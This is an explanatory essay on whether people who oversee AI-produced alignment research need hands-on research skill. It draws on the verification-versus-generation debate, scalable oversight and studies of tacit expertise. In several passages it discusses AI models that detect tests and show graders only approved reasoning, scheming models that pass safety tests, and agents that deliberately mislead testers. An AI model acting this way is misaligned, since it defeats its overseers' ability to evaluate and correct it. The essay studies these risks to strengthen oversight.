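# Must the people who oversee AI alignment research be able to do it themselves?

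## What overseers of alignment research do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check whether they do. It includes training methods, tests for deception, tools for examining a model's inner workings, and audits of new models. Alignment concerns a system's motives, so Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that an aligned system might not be capable enough to do what its user wants, or could faithfully help a scammer. The field is small. The same article estimates that about 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025.

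AI systems now do much alignment research. An overseer still has to decide whether a piece of the AI's work is sound and whether anyone may act on it. People in the field disagree about whether overseers can do this without being able to do the research. The disagreement matters in practice because a laboratory could have its overseers do some research without AI to keep their skill. Such a rule or habit, called a practice regime, takes time away from other work.

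### One project from question to conclusion

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one (reprinted in the newsletter Fred Talks, 2026). This matters because people may end up in the weaker model's position. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer). Nobody can yet run the experiment with a person and a vastly superhuman machine, so researchers use two models instead.

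The measurement needs two reference points. One is the weak model's own score on the task (call it *w*). The other is the strong model's score when its feedback is flawless (*p*). The distance between them is the loss if the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor. A new method may use only the weak feedback, and if it brings the strong model to a score of *s*, it has closed this share of the gap:

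(*s* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to Claude agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out work using software tools. The agents ran for 800 hours in total, cost about $18,000 and closed 97%. If the weak model scored 60 on its own and the strong model scored 80 with flawless feedback, the human method would reach 64.6 and the agents' method 79.4.

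This project is in scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Such methods are still used mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production. A method that really closed 97% of the gap would therefore be very valuable, and someone has to judge whether this one does.

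### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot from August 2026 of the company's research as a whole. According to the figures Bodkin and colleagues take from it, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. To lead means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. The labels come from an automation scale by the research group Epoch AI, which rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5.

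The definition behind the 26% figure doesn't require the supervising person to understand the work, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's research and development, so the share for alignment research alone could be higher or lower. By May 2026 Claude had written a much larger share of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, more than 80%, so apparently a model can write most of the code while people still direct most of the projects.

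METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a limited outside check on Anthropic by studying about 11 weeks of its internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the speed-up (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully retrace the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

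Much alignment research is not "well specified". Transformer notes that the field lacks clear correct answers to check against, and that a model that detects a test could show its graders only the reasoning they would approve of. Work is hard to verify when no available test, score or proof settles its quality, so assessing it depends on judgement. The weak-supervisor project is relatively easy to verify because it has a score, though the score leaves many questions unanswered.

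### Four tasks, and what each asks of a person

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. In practice, an overseer's work consists of four tasks, which one person may do alone or a company may split among several people.

Overseers choose what to pursue. Before any agent ran, people at Anthropic had picked the question and the measure. That choice takes research taste, which is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what results mean. It also shaped the later work, because agents can work for hundreds of hours on a problem if each attempt gets a score. If the question had been whether a certain model hides its aims, the attempts could not have been scored this way, and the agents would have needed far more human judgement along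 the way. An overseer who always picks questions that can be scored will get plenty of results, but they may be about the wrong things.

**Finding errors.** An overseer reviewing the 97% result would want to check whether the correct answers leaked into the data that the agents could see, and whether the scoring code does what its description says. Eight hundred hours is enough time for many attempts, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck, so the overseer would also want to see the winning method run again on fresh data. An automated checker, meaning an AI or software tool that looks for errors before or alongside a person, can do some of this.

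**Interpreting results.** The number can be correct and still mean less than it seems to. A weak model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and a method that corrects for those need not correct for the mistakes of a tired human expert. The comparison with the human researchers also needs care. If a week is 40 hours, two people put in about 80 hours against the agents' 800, so 97% against 23% does not show that the agents achieve more per hour. (They may well be cheaper, at about 22.50 dollars an hour.)

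**Deciding whether to act.** Anthropic could use the new method to train its next model, record it as a promising lead, or treat the episode as a reason to hand more alignment research to agents. The risks of these choices differ greatly. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a flaw that passes from research into a trained model is expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and may escape detection altogether. Evidence that justifies another experiment may therefore be much too weak to justify using the method in training.

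All four tasks involve judging. People disagree about whether they also require production skill, which is the ability to frame a question, design and run the experiment, and draw the conclusion oneself. Checking skill, the ability to tell sound research from flawed research done by someone else, might be enough. The answer may differ by task. It seems a careful outsider could learn to spot a leak in a dataset, but it is less obvious how anyone could learn to choose good questions without having pursued a bad one.

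### Three claims about who needs the skill

"Overseers must be able to do the research" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another:

1. Every overseer must be able to produce alignment research now.
2. Every overseer must have produced it at some time in the past.
3. Someone in the organisation must still be able to produce it.

A head of research who ran experiments for ten years and then stopped may no longer be able to run them. A company can keep that ability without requiring it of every overseer, for example by having six people still do research by hand while two hundred others review what AI agents produce.

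The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* takes the most demanding position, proposing to test whether a human overseer "could still do the job without the AI". Bodkin and colleagues propose a looser requirement of a different kind. In their audits, the people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent examiners without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. For each important aspect, at least one person on the team must be able to answer, since Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to answer for everything. These audits test understanding, and a person might explain an experiment perfectly well without being able to build it.

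Regular practice most directly serves overseers' present ability to do research. The burden is greatest if every overseer needs that ability, because all of them must then practise. If it is enough for someone in the organisation to keep it, a small team or a rotation will do. Regular practice does almost nothing to supply past experience, which a company gets by hiring people who have it or by training newcomers. Once newcomers arrive who have only ever worked through agents, the supply of people with past experience starts to shrink. The company must then give these newcomers a first period of research by hand, which is more like an apprenticeship than a pilot's refresher course.

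### Lost skill, overload and automation bias

An overseer may let a flawed result through for reasons other than lost skill. She may have had forty results to read that day, or she may have seen that an automated checker had passed the work and looked no further. The second is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and so overlook its errors.

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from capacity, the expertise and resources available for oversight. These terms help separate lost skill, overload and automation bias. Lost skill lowers capacity, while overload arises when faster research raises the amount of oversight needed. Automation bias doesn't reduce skill or staffing, but it leads overseers to leave them unused.

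The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint on development at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to threaten oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The remedies they and others discuss have little to do with anyone's research skill: reviewing a sample, focusing on the riskiest work, or holding output until people catch up.

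Automation bias affects even competent people. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or overlooked what the system had missed. Their error rates reached around 55%, although they had the information they needed to check. Accountability is the better-supported remedy here. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less.

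In real organisations the failures occur together. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". Practice might restore the ability, but it is less clear how it would affect the will.

A company could find out why its reviewers miss errors by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in otherwise verified work and recording who catches them. If a reviewer reads 100 reports, 20 of them with a planted mistake, and flags 15 of those 20, her detection rate, the share of real errors she catches, is 75%. If she also flags 8 of the 80 sound reports, her false-alarm rate, the share of sound work she wrongly marks as flawed, is 10%. The company needs both rates because a reviewer who flagged every report would have a perfect detection rate. It can then vary the conditions to find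 the cause of the missed errors. A reviewer who misses them even with ample time and no automated verdict in view lacks the skill to find them. If she catches them in those conditions but misses them at the end of a long queue, she is overloaded. If she misses them only after an automated checker has approved the report, she has automation bias. Having reviewers practice research by hand addresses only the lack of skill, and it could make overload worse by leaving them less time to review.

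### The case for practice and the case against

Supporters of practice regimes point out that skills fade without use. The World Economic Forum article argues that the better AI gets, the more work people hand to it, and the fewer chances they have to exercise the judgement that oversight depends on. Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and the article recommends that institutions be responsible for giving knowledge workers similar structured practice, rather than leaving it to personal resolve. Chan and colleagues say that AI researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the ground-level understanding of systems and code that they need to identify errors. Some of that understanding is probably tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, so no manual or briefing would replace it. Supporters see practice as insurance, because a company that waits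 until it has reason to distrust its AI may find that it has no one left who can work without it.

Opponents argue that the hours researchers spend working by hand slow down safety research. They say checking is generally easier than producing, so an overseer can judge work that she could not have made. An analogy from Chan and colleagues supports this side. Programmers who moved from assembly language, which spells out each step for the processor, to higher-level languages lost direct contact with the machine but could write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. Automation can also free researchers from routine coding, which gives them more time for oversight, and it may yield automated checkers that outperform people. If models keep improving at their present pace, a safety team falls further behind the systems it studies with every week it spends working by hand.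 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options" than to automate the safety work too.

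## The argument that checking is easier than producing

Much of the case against practice regimes depends on the claim that checking is easier than producing. This claim has its clearest support in computer science and mathematics, where people can state it exactly.

### Puzzles, factors and proofs

Take a small sudoku with four rows and four columns. Every row, every column and every two-by-two corner block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The puzzle gives four of the sixteen cells, and somebody hands in this solution:

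```
1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

To check a completed four-by-four sudoku, a reader goes through four rows, four columns and four blocks, or 48 cells counting repeats, and confirms that the four given numbers are unchanged. Trying every way to fill the twelve blanks could take up to 4¹² attempts, or about 16.8 million. Clever solvers skip most of these, but the gap between checking and solving grows quickly with the size of the grid. Checking an ordinary nine-by-nine sudoku means looking at 243 cells, again counting repeats, while 55 blanks allow about 3 × 10⁵² fillings. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists sudoku among the prime examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve.

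Computer scientists have a name, NP, for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure *V* with these properties:

- If the answer for a case *x* is yes, some piece of evidence *w*, called a witness, makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept.
- If the answer is no, *V*(*x*, *w*) rejects every *w*.
- The length of *w* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They do not grow like 2ⁿ.

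For sudoku, *x* is the puzzle, the question is whether it has a solution, and *w* is a filled-in grid. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also *solve* within such a time limit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems will always be slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check.

Internet security relies on problems whose answers are much harder to produce than to check. Anyone can multiply two 1,000-digit primes, but recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible. Confirming a correct answer takes only a split second. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, applies the same reasoning to generative AI, arguing that its unreliability is tolerable where its output is easy to check.

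However, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, the definition of NP requires evidence only for a "yes" answer. A filled-in grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but no single grid can show that it has none. Overseers often need the negative answer, for example that a training method has no flaw. A colleague could point to a flaw if there were one, but has nothing similar to point to when there isn't.

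Machine-checked proof gets around part of this problem. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Since it is possible to prove that something does *not* exist, a proof can serve as evidence for a negative answer. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it usually takes minutes or hours, and the checker has no mathematical ability beyond applying the rules. The checker is probably the best example of something that can reliably check work it could not have done.

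### How strong the claim has to be

Most alignment research is not written as formal proof, but Leike argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that checking is still easier than producing in academic research, including alignment research. His plans depended on this. His *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed that people need not solve alignment once and for all, but could build a system just good enough to help them find better alignment techniques. At OpenAI, Leike and Sutskever turned this into a four-year programme to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed the programme in an AXRP podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

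Somebody then has to recognise good alignment research when the system delivers it. In the comments under Leike's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that anyone could. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. Wentworth argued that if developers select proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they automatically also reward proposals that fool the reviewer.

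Another commenter illustrated this worry with invented numbers. Suppose that of all possible 10,000-bit texts, 2²⁰⁰ look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Longer review reduces the number of convincing texts. According to a guess in a later comment, 2¹⁵⁰ might still convince a top researcher after five years of thought, which would leave about 10¹⁵ convincing texts for every correct one.

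Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied that persuasive nonsense outnumbers truth for human authors too, yet it is only partly true that almost all their work is persuasive and bad. He also found it suspicious that the reviewer's ability made no difference to the argument. He thought a short review is easier to fool than to satisfy honestly, but that when the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes, it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work". Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust it, whereas an AI may reason very differently from the account it gives.

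Leike separated a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can tell all the good proposals from the bad, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters less, because the system can generate more. Leike thought the strong claim was unlikely to be true, although it might hold for the first systems that do useful alignment research. The weak claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that the weak claim would be enough.

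The strong claim is demanding. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer catches 99% of the bad ones while wrongly rejecting half of the good ones. She accepts 5 good proposals and about 10 bad ones, so about two thirds of what she approves is bad, even though her detection rate is superb by most standards. The weak claim is much less demanding, but both sides of its comparison involve a person with AI help, so it leaves open how much the person has to know.

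### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth (2022) raised a more basic objection to the appeal to NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Computer scientists define NP to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows only that checking is easier than producing for those problems.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, someone could write a program *D* that runs the algorithm on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". The algorithm would be wrong about *D* either way.

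Several commenters replied that the example withholds the evidence a checker would normally get. If a programmer says that a program halts within *N* steps, anyone can check by running it for *N* steps. A commenter made the same point with primes. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and announce that the product has exactly two prime factors, but confirming this from the product alone is very hard. It becomes easy if that person has to supply the factors.

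*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes the belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone supplies. So the difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the producer must supply. A company can require its agents to provide the raw data, the code, the failed attempts and a test that would have come out differently if the conclusion were wrong.

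Wentworth's more serious objection, I think many readers will agree, needs no theorem.

The properties people can check may not include the ones that matter. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes looking around his house at the refrigerator, the desk and the flip-flops. He expects that if he researched any of them deeply, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he had never thought to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same of delegated alignment work, because people "don't even understand what we want or know what to pay attention to".

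Wentworth's software example is closer to what overseers do. A contractor delivers a large piece of code, and the customer wants to know whether it does what she wants and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle establish both. But Wentworth says that writing down what she wants in the tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even if she understands what she wants well enough to write it down.

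### Sending unclear work back

Christiano's argument starts from everyday delegation. In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post, he observed that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wentworth countered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers may miss things. He said that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation can work as long as cheats have a meaningful chance of getting caught.

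He also argued that a reviewer does not have to judge every borderline case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an overseer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. In research, this would mean that agents must write for their overseers, and work nobody can follow does not count as finished.

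This is a good rule, and it answers much of the halting example, but it protects an overseer only when she notices that she is confused. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post distinguished outputs that leave the reviewer unsure, which she can reject, from outputs that she feels sure about but has misjudged. The commenter thought good reviewers seldom misjudge work in this way, though bugs still get past them. Sending unclear work back doesn't catch these errors, and it will hold up some correct research that is hard to explain clearly.

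Christiano proposes using AI to find hidden errors. He accepts that security flaws are hard to find, because an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender has to cover everything, but he says a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking programs with concealed malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when shown them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this does not work, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Another commenter asked how the process ends, since an AI that keeps pointing out problems never establishes that none remain.

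Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the relative claim that checking is easier than producing with the absolute claim that checking is reliable. A buyer may find it far easier to spot a refrigerator's faults than to build a refrigerator, and still miss most of the faults. Christiano mainly needs the relative claim, since he is comparing delegation with people doing everything themselves. An overseer deciding whether to train a model on a new method needs the absolute one, because she has to catch the method's faults however hard it would have been to produce.

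### Which alignment research is easy to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), groups research by how people can evaluate it, which helps show where in alignment research checking is easier than producing. In some work, such as Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, the main question is whether a number improved. Empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science. For example, researchers might give a model a hidden objective and see which auditing techniques reveal it. Readers still have to interpret the result, but an interpretation usually leads to predictions that another experiment can test.

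Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, lacks such tests at the time people must evaluate it, so they can only think and argue about it. Examples include arguments about how a future model might come to deceive its developers, and overall strategies for making AI safe. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

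Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because experts in the experimental sciences have a good record of reaching agreement and making progress. He worries much more about conceptual research, since philosophers and futurists go on disagreeing for decades. As an example from alignment, he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the effective altruism movement had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, though both were honest.

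A company could therefore exploit the asymmetry by giving its agents mostly empirical work, and Carlsmith recommends using large amounts of it to improve the evaluation of everything else. The company could not avoid conceptual work altogether, because someone has to judge from many experiments whether a model is safe, and Carlsmith regards that as at least partly conceptual.

He also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by following its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and its peer review. Most real judgements use both. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much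 weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could more easily invent it.

An overseer can usually assume that human colleagues are trying to do good research. Carlsmith notes that evidence of this is harder to get for AI systems, so the overseer has to rely more on judging the output. One substitute is to study how a model generalises. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test whether it also does well on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. This could spare an overseer from judging the level 3 answers directly. But somebody has to decide whether the step from level 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, which is itself a research question. A model that deliberately misleads its testers could also make this evidence unreliable.

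### How far scalable oversight could replace expertise

Several methods of scalable oversight can be used in sequence. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the 97% result from the weak-supervisor project is sound.

1. An AI splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the correct answers leaked into the agents' data.
2. Two AIs debate each disputed point, one defending the result and the other attacking it. The overseer follows the dispute down to a detail that she can check, such as a particular line of code.
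3. Developers record many such verdicts and train an AI to imitate them.
4. The trained AI judges far more cases than people could, and it helps with the next, harder round of evaluation.

The overseer needs much less knowledge at step 2 than she would to review the whole project alone. If one line of code copies the answers into the training data, a debater can show her the line and explain what it does. The procedure applies Christiano's point about security flaws.

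Carlsmith tests the idea on an extreme case. A giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, has to evaluate a novel piece of string theory. AI systems divide the theory into many small questions and debate the relevant considerations in front of the workers. Carlsmith still thinks the workers would be badly placed to judge it. He adds that professional string theorists might be in the same position if the physics came from a superhuman AI.

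This thought experiment shows what Carlsmith finds plausible but does not measure anything. A worker who can check a single algebraic step may not know whether the disputed step is important, or whether both debaters have assumed something that no physicist would accept. Carlsmith thinks evaluating research at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research. He also suggests a real experiment, in which developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. Those physicists would have general training in physics but would not be able to do string theory, so their position would be much closer than the worker's to that of an overseer who has stopped doing research by hand.

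### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) describes how AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that the next model is safe, even if they are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Many worries about AI-produced safety research involve sabotage by the AI, which the paper sets aside.

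Whether the argument holds depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't specify how. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a far more capable model is also fuzzy, but it is hard to supervise because developers cannot safely give that model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what happens. They have to rely on indirect measures and judge how relevant those are.

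Agents trained on human approval will then tend to make the errors that humans approve of. This is a more specific form of Wentworth's Goodhart objection. A commenter on Leike's post noted that the objection applies to systems that learn from reviewers' ratings, and much less to systems that only imitate existing research. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes may not think to check the file name.

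An overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound, and a reviewer who checks each paper separately will then find nothing wrong. Suppose a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten tests, an honest model always passes, and developers initially think the two are equally likely. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten tests depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming model passes every test when that assumption is false, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 1 in 11. These numbers are only an illustration, but Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of failure.

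Scalable oversight may not fix this, because some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment reveals about the next model. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Other sciences correct such mistakes over time as later experiments fail, but in alignment a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

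The paper does not measure how many errors reviewers miss, so its conclusion that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research is a possibility rather than a finding. It also supports practice regimes less than their advocates might hope, because keeping experts' research skills sharp may not remove a blind spot they share. Nineteenth-century physicists could do physics, yet they widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues therefore put their hopes mainly in better ways to train and evaluate the agents.

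### Less time does not mean less skill

Even if checking an alignment paper takes a tenth of the time that producing it took, the checker may need just as much skill. Results about NP count the steps of a computation, which any computer can carry out, but people differ in which steps they can take at all. Checking a sudoku takes less time and less skill than solving it, so a child can check one that she could never solve. A mathematician may need a week to check a proof that took a colleague a year, while someone without the training would be unable to check it even in ten years.

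Checking a yes-or-no problem is provably never harder than solving it, as a commenter under Wentworth's 2022 post explained, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem afresh. A human overseer can do this only if she is able to do the work herself.

Learning to check a solution can even be most of the work of producing one. In the discussion of Leike's post, a commenter gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers had spent decades learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. The commenter guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring it. The example shows how a particular cipher can be quick to check even though learning to check ciphers took decades.

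Proof-checking software seems to avoid the problem, since it needs no talent and makes almost no mistakes. Human experts are less reliable. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the gap, whereas a proof checker would have rejected the proof. However, a proof checker cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

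An AI could deliver a machine-checked proof that any model meeting conditions A and B never deceives its users. If no model can meet both conditions, the theorem is true but useless, and the checker still accepts it. The checker also accepts it if the formal definition of "deceive" covers false statements but omits true ones chosen to mislead. Wentworth similarly argues that if an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him by his own long-term values, he could not tell whether the proof relied on the right assumptions about those values.

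A person could perhaps learn to read formal statements well without ever having found a proof, so these cases do not establish that overseers need to be able to produce the work themselves. They do show that someone has to know what a good result would look like before the checking starts, and the two sides are closer on this point than their dispute suggests. In the comments on Leike's post, Christiano gave this as a reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves, saying that being really good at it makes it more likely "that we know what to look for".

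## The argument that judgement comes from doing the work

Christiano's remark that doing alignment research helps people know what to look for is a brief version of an older argument about scientific judgement. In full, it runs:

1. Nobody can judge novel research just by following rules.
2. Judges therefore rely on tacit knowledge, especially of how experiments fail.
3. People gain that knowledge only by doing experiments.
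4. So overseers who stop doing research will become worse at judging it.

Most of the dispute is over whether doing experiments is really the only way to gain the knowledge.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. One of his examples is that people recognise a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies his account to the laboratory. Experienced researchers can notice that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to give all their reasons for suspecting a problem.

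Even following a rule takes knowledge that the rule leaves out. The sociologist Harry Collins gives an example from algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). A pupil who has memorised how to solve equations must also know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. No list of such conventions would tell her how to use *x* in every future case.

Collins then looked at how this kind of knowledge spreads. In 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device the year before. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Everyone who passed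 on the skill had built a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and they failed.

The experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins gave another example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one of the leads too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

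Most of this evidence concerns building a laser. Judging whether a TEA laser worked took no skill, since a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. In one episode that does concern judgement, a scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. The scientist said that only previous experience had made this visible. The study is also limited as evidence about tacit knowledge, because some laboratories were competing and deliberately withheld details, and Collins thought the field was probably unusually well suited to illustrating his thesis.

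His next subject, gravitational-wave physics, is closer to an overseer's situation. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are minute ripples in space and time. When Collins visited the field in 1972, scientists disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything, so they couldn't use a detector's output to tell whether it worked. Repeating the experiment didn't settle the matter, because they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. An overseer has the same difficulty when a new test finds no deception in a model, because the result could mean either that the model is honest or that the test doesn't work.

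### Fluency without practice

Collins's later work provides the main argument that people can judge research without being able to do it. He and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a person can come to understand a practice through its spoken language alone, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

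On this view tacit knowledge is still essential, but people can absorb it through long conversation with practitioners. Reading papers or taking a course is not enough. Collins and Evans think peer review would be impossible if people could not learn this way, since reviewers often assess work they do not do themselves. They say much the same of people who manage technical projects.

Some of Collins and Evans's evidence comes from imitation games, in which a judge questions a member of a group and someone pretending to be one. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. Collins and Evans had expected this case to show the limit of what people can learn from talk, and were surprised when it didn't.

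Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but says Collins and Evans draw it vaguely and inconsistently. Ribeiro found that people with more exposure to practical work tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that these people also hear more talk about the work, so the finding cannot separate the effect of practice from that of conversation. Their reply is fair, but the same problem makes their own claim hard to prove.

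### The gravitational-wave tests

Collins spent about ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, starting in the mid-1990s. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors, but he could talk physics with them over lunch. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of what he had learned.

In the first test, reported in *Nature* in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions. Nine other physicists in the field read the answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two took Collins for the physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited out signs of personal style.

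By 2015 Collins was going to only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. A physics professor wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. Collins also marked all the answers, four months after writing his own.

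| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew the work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew the work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

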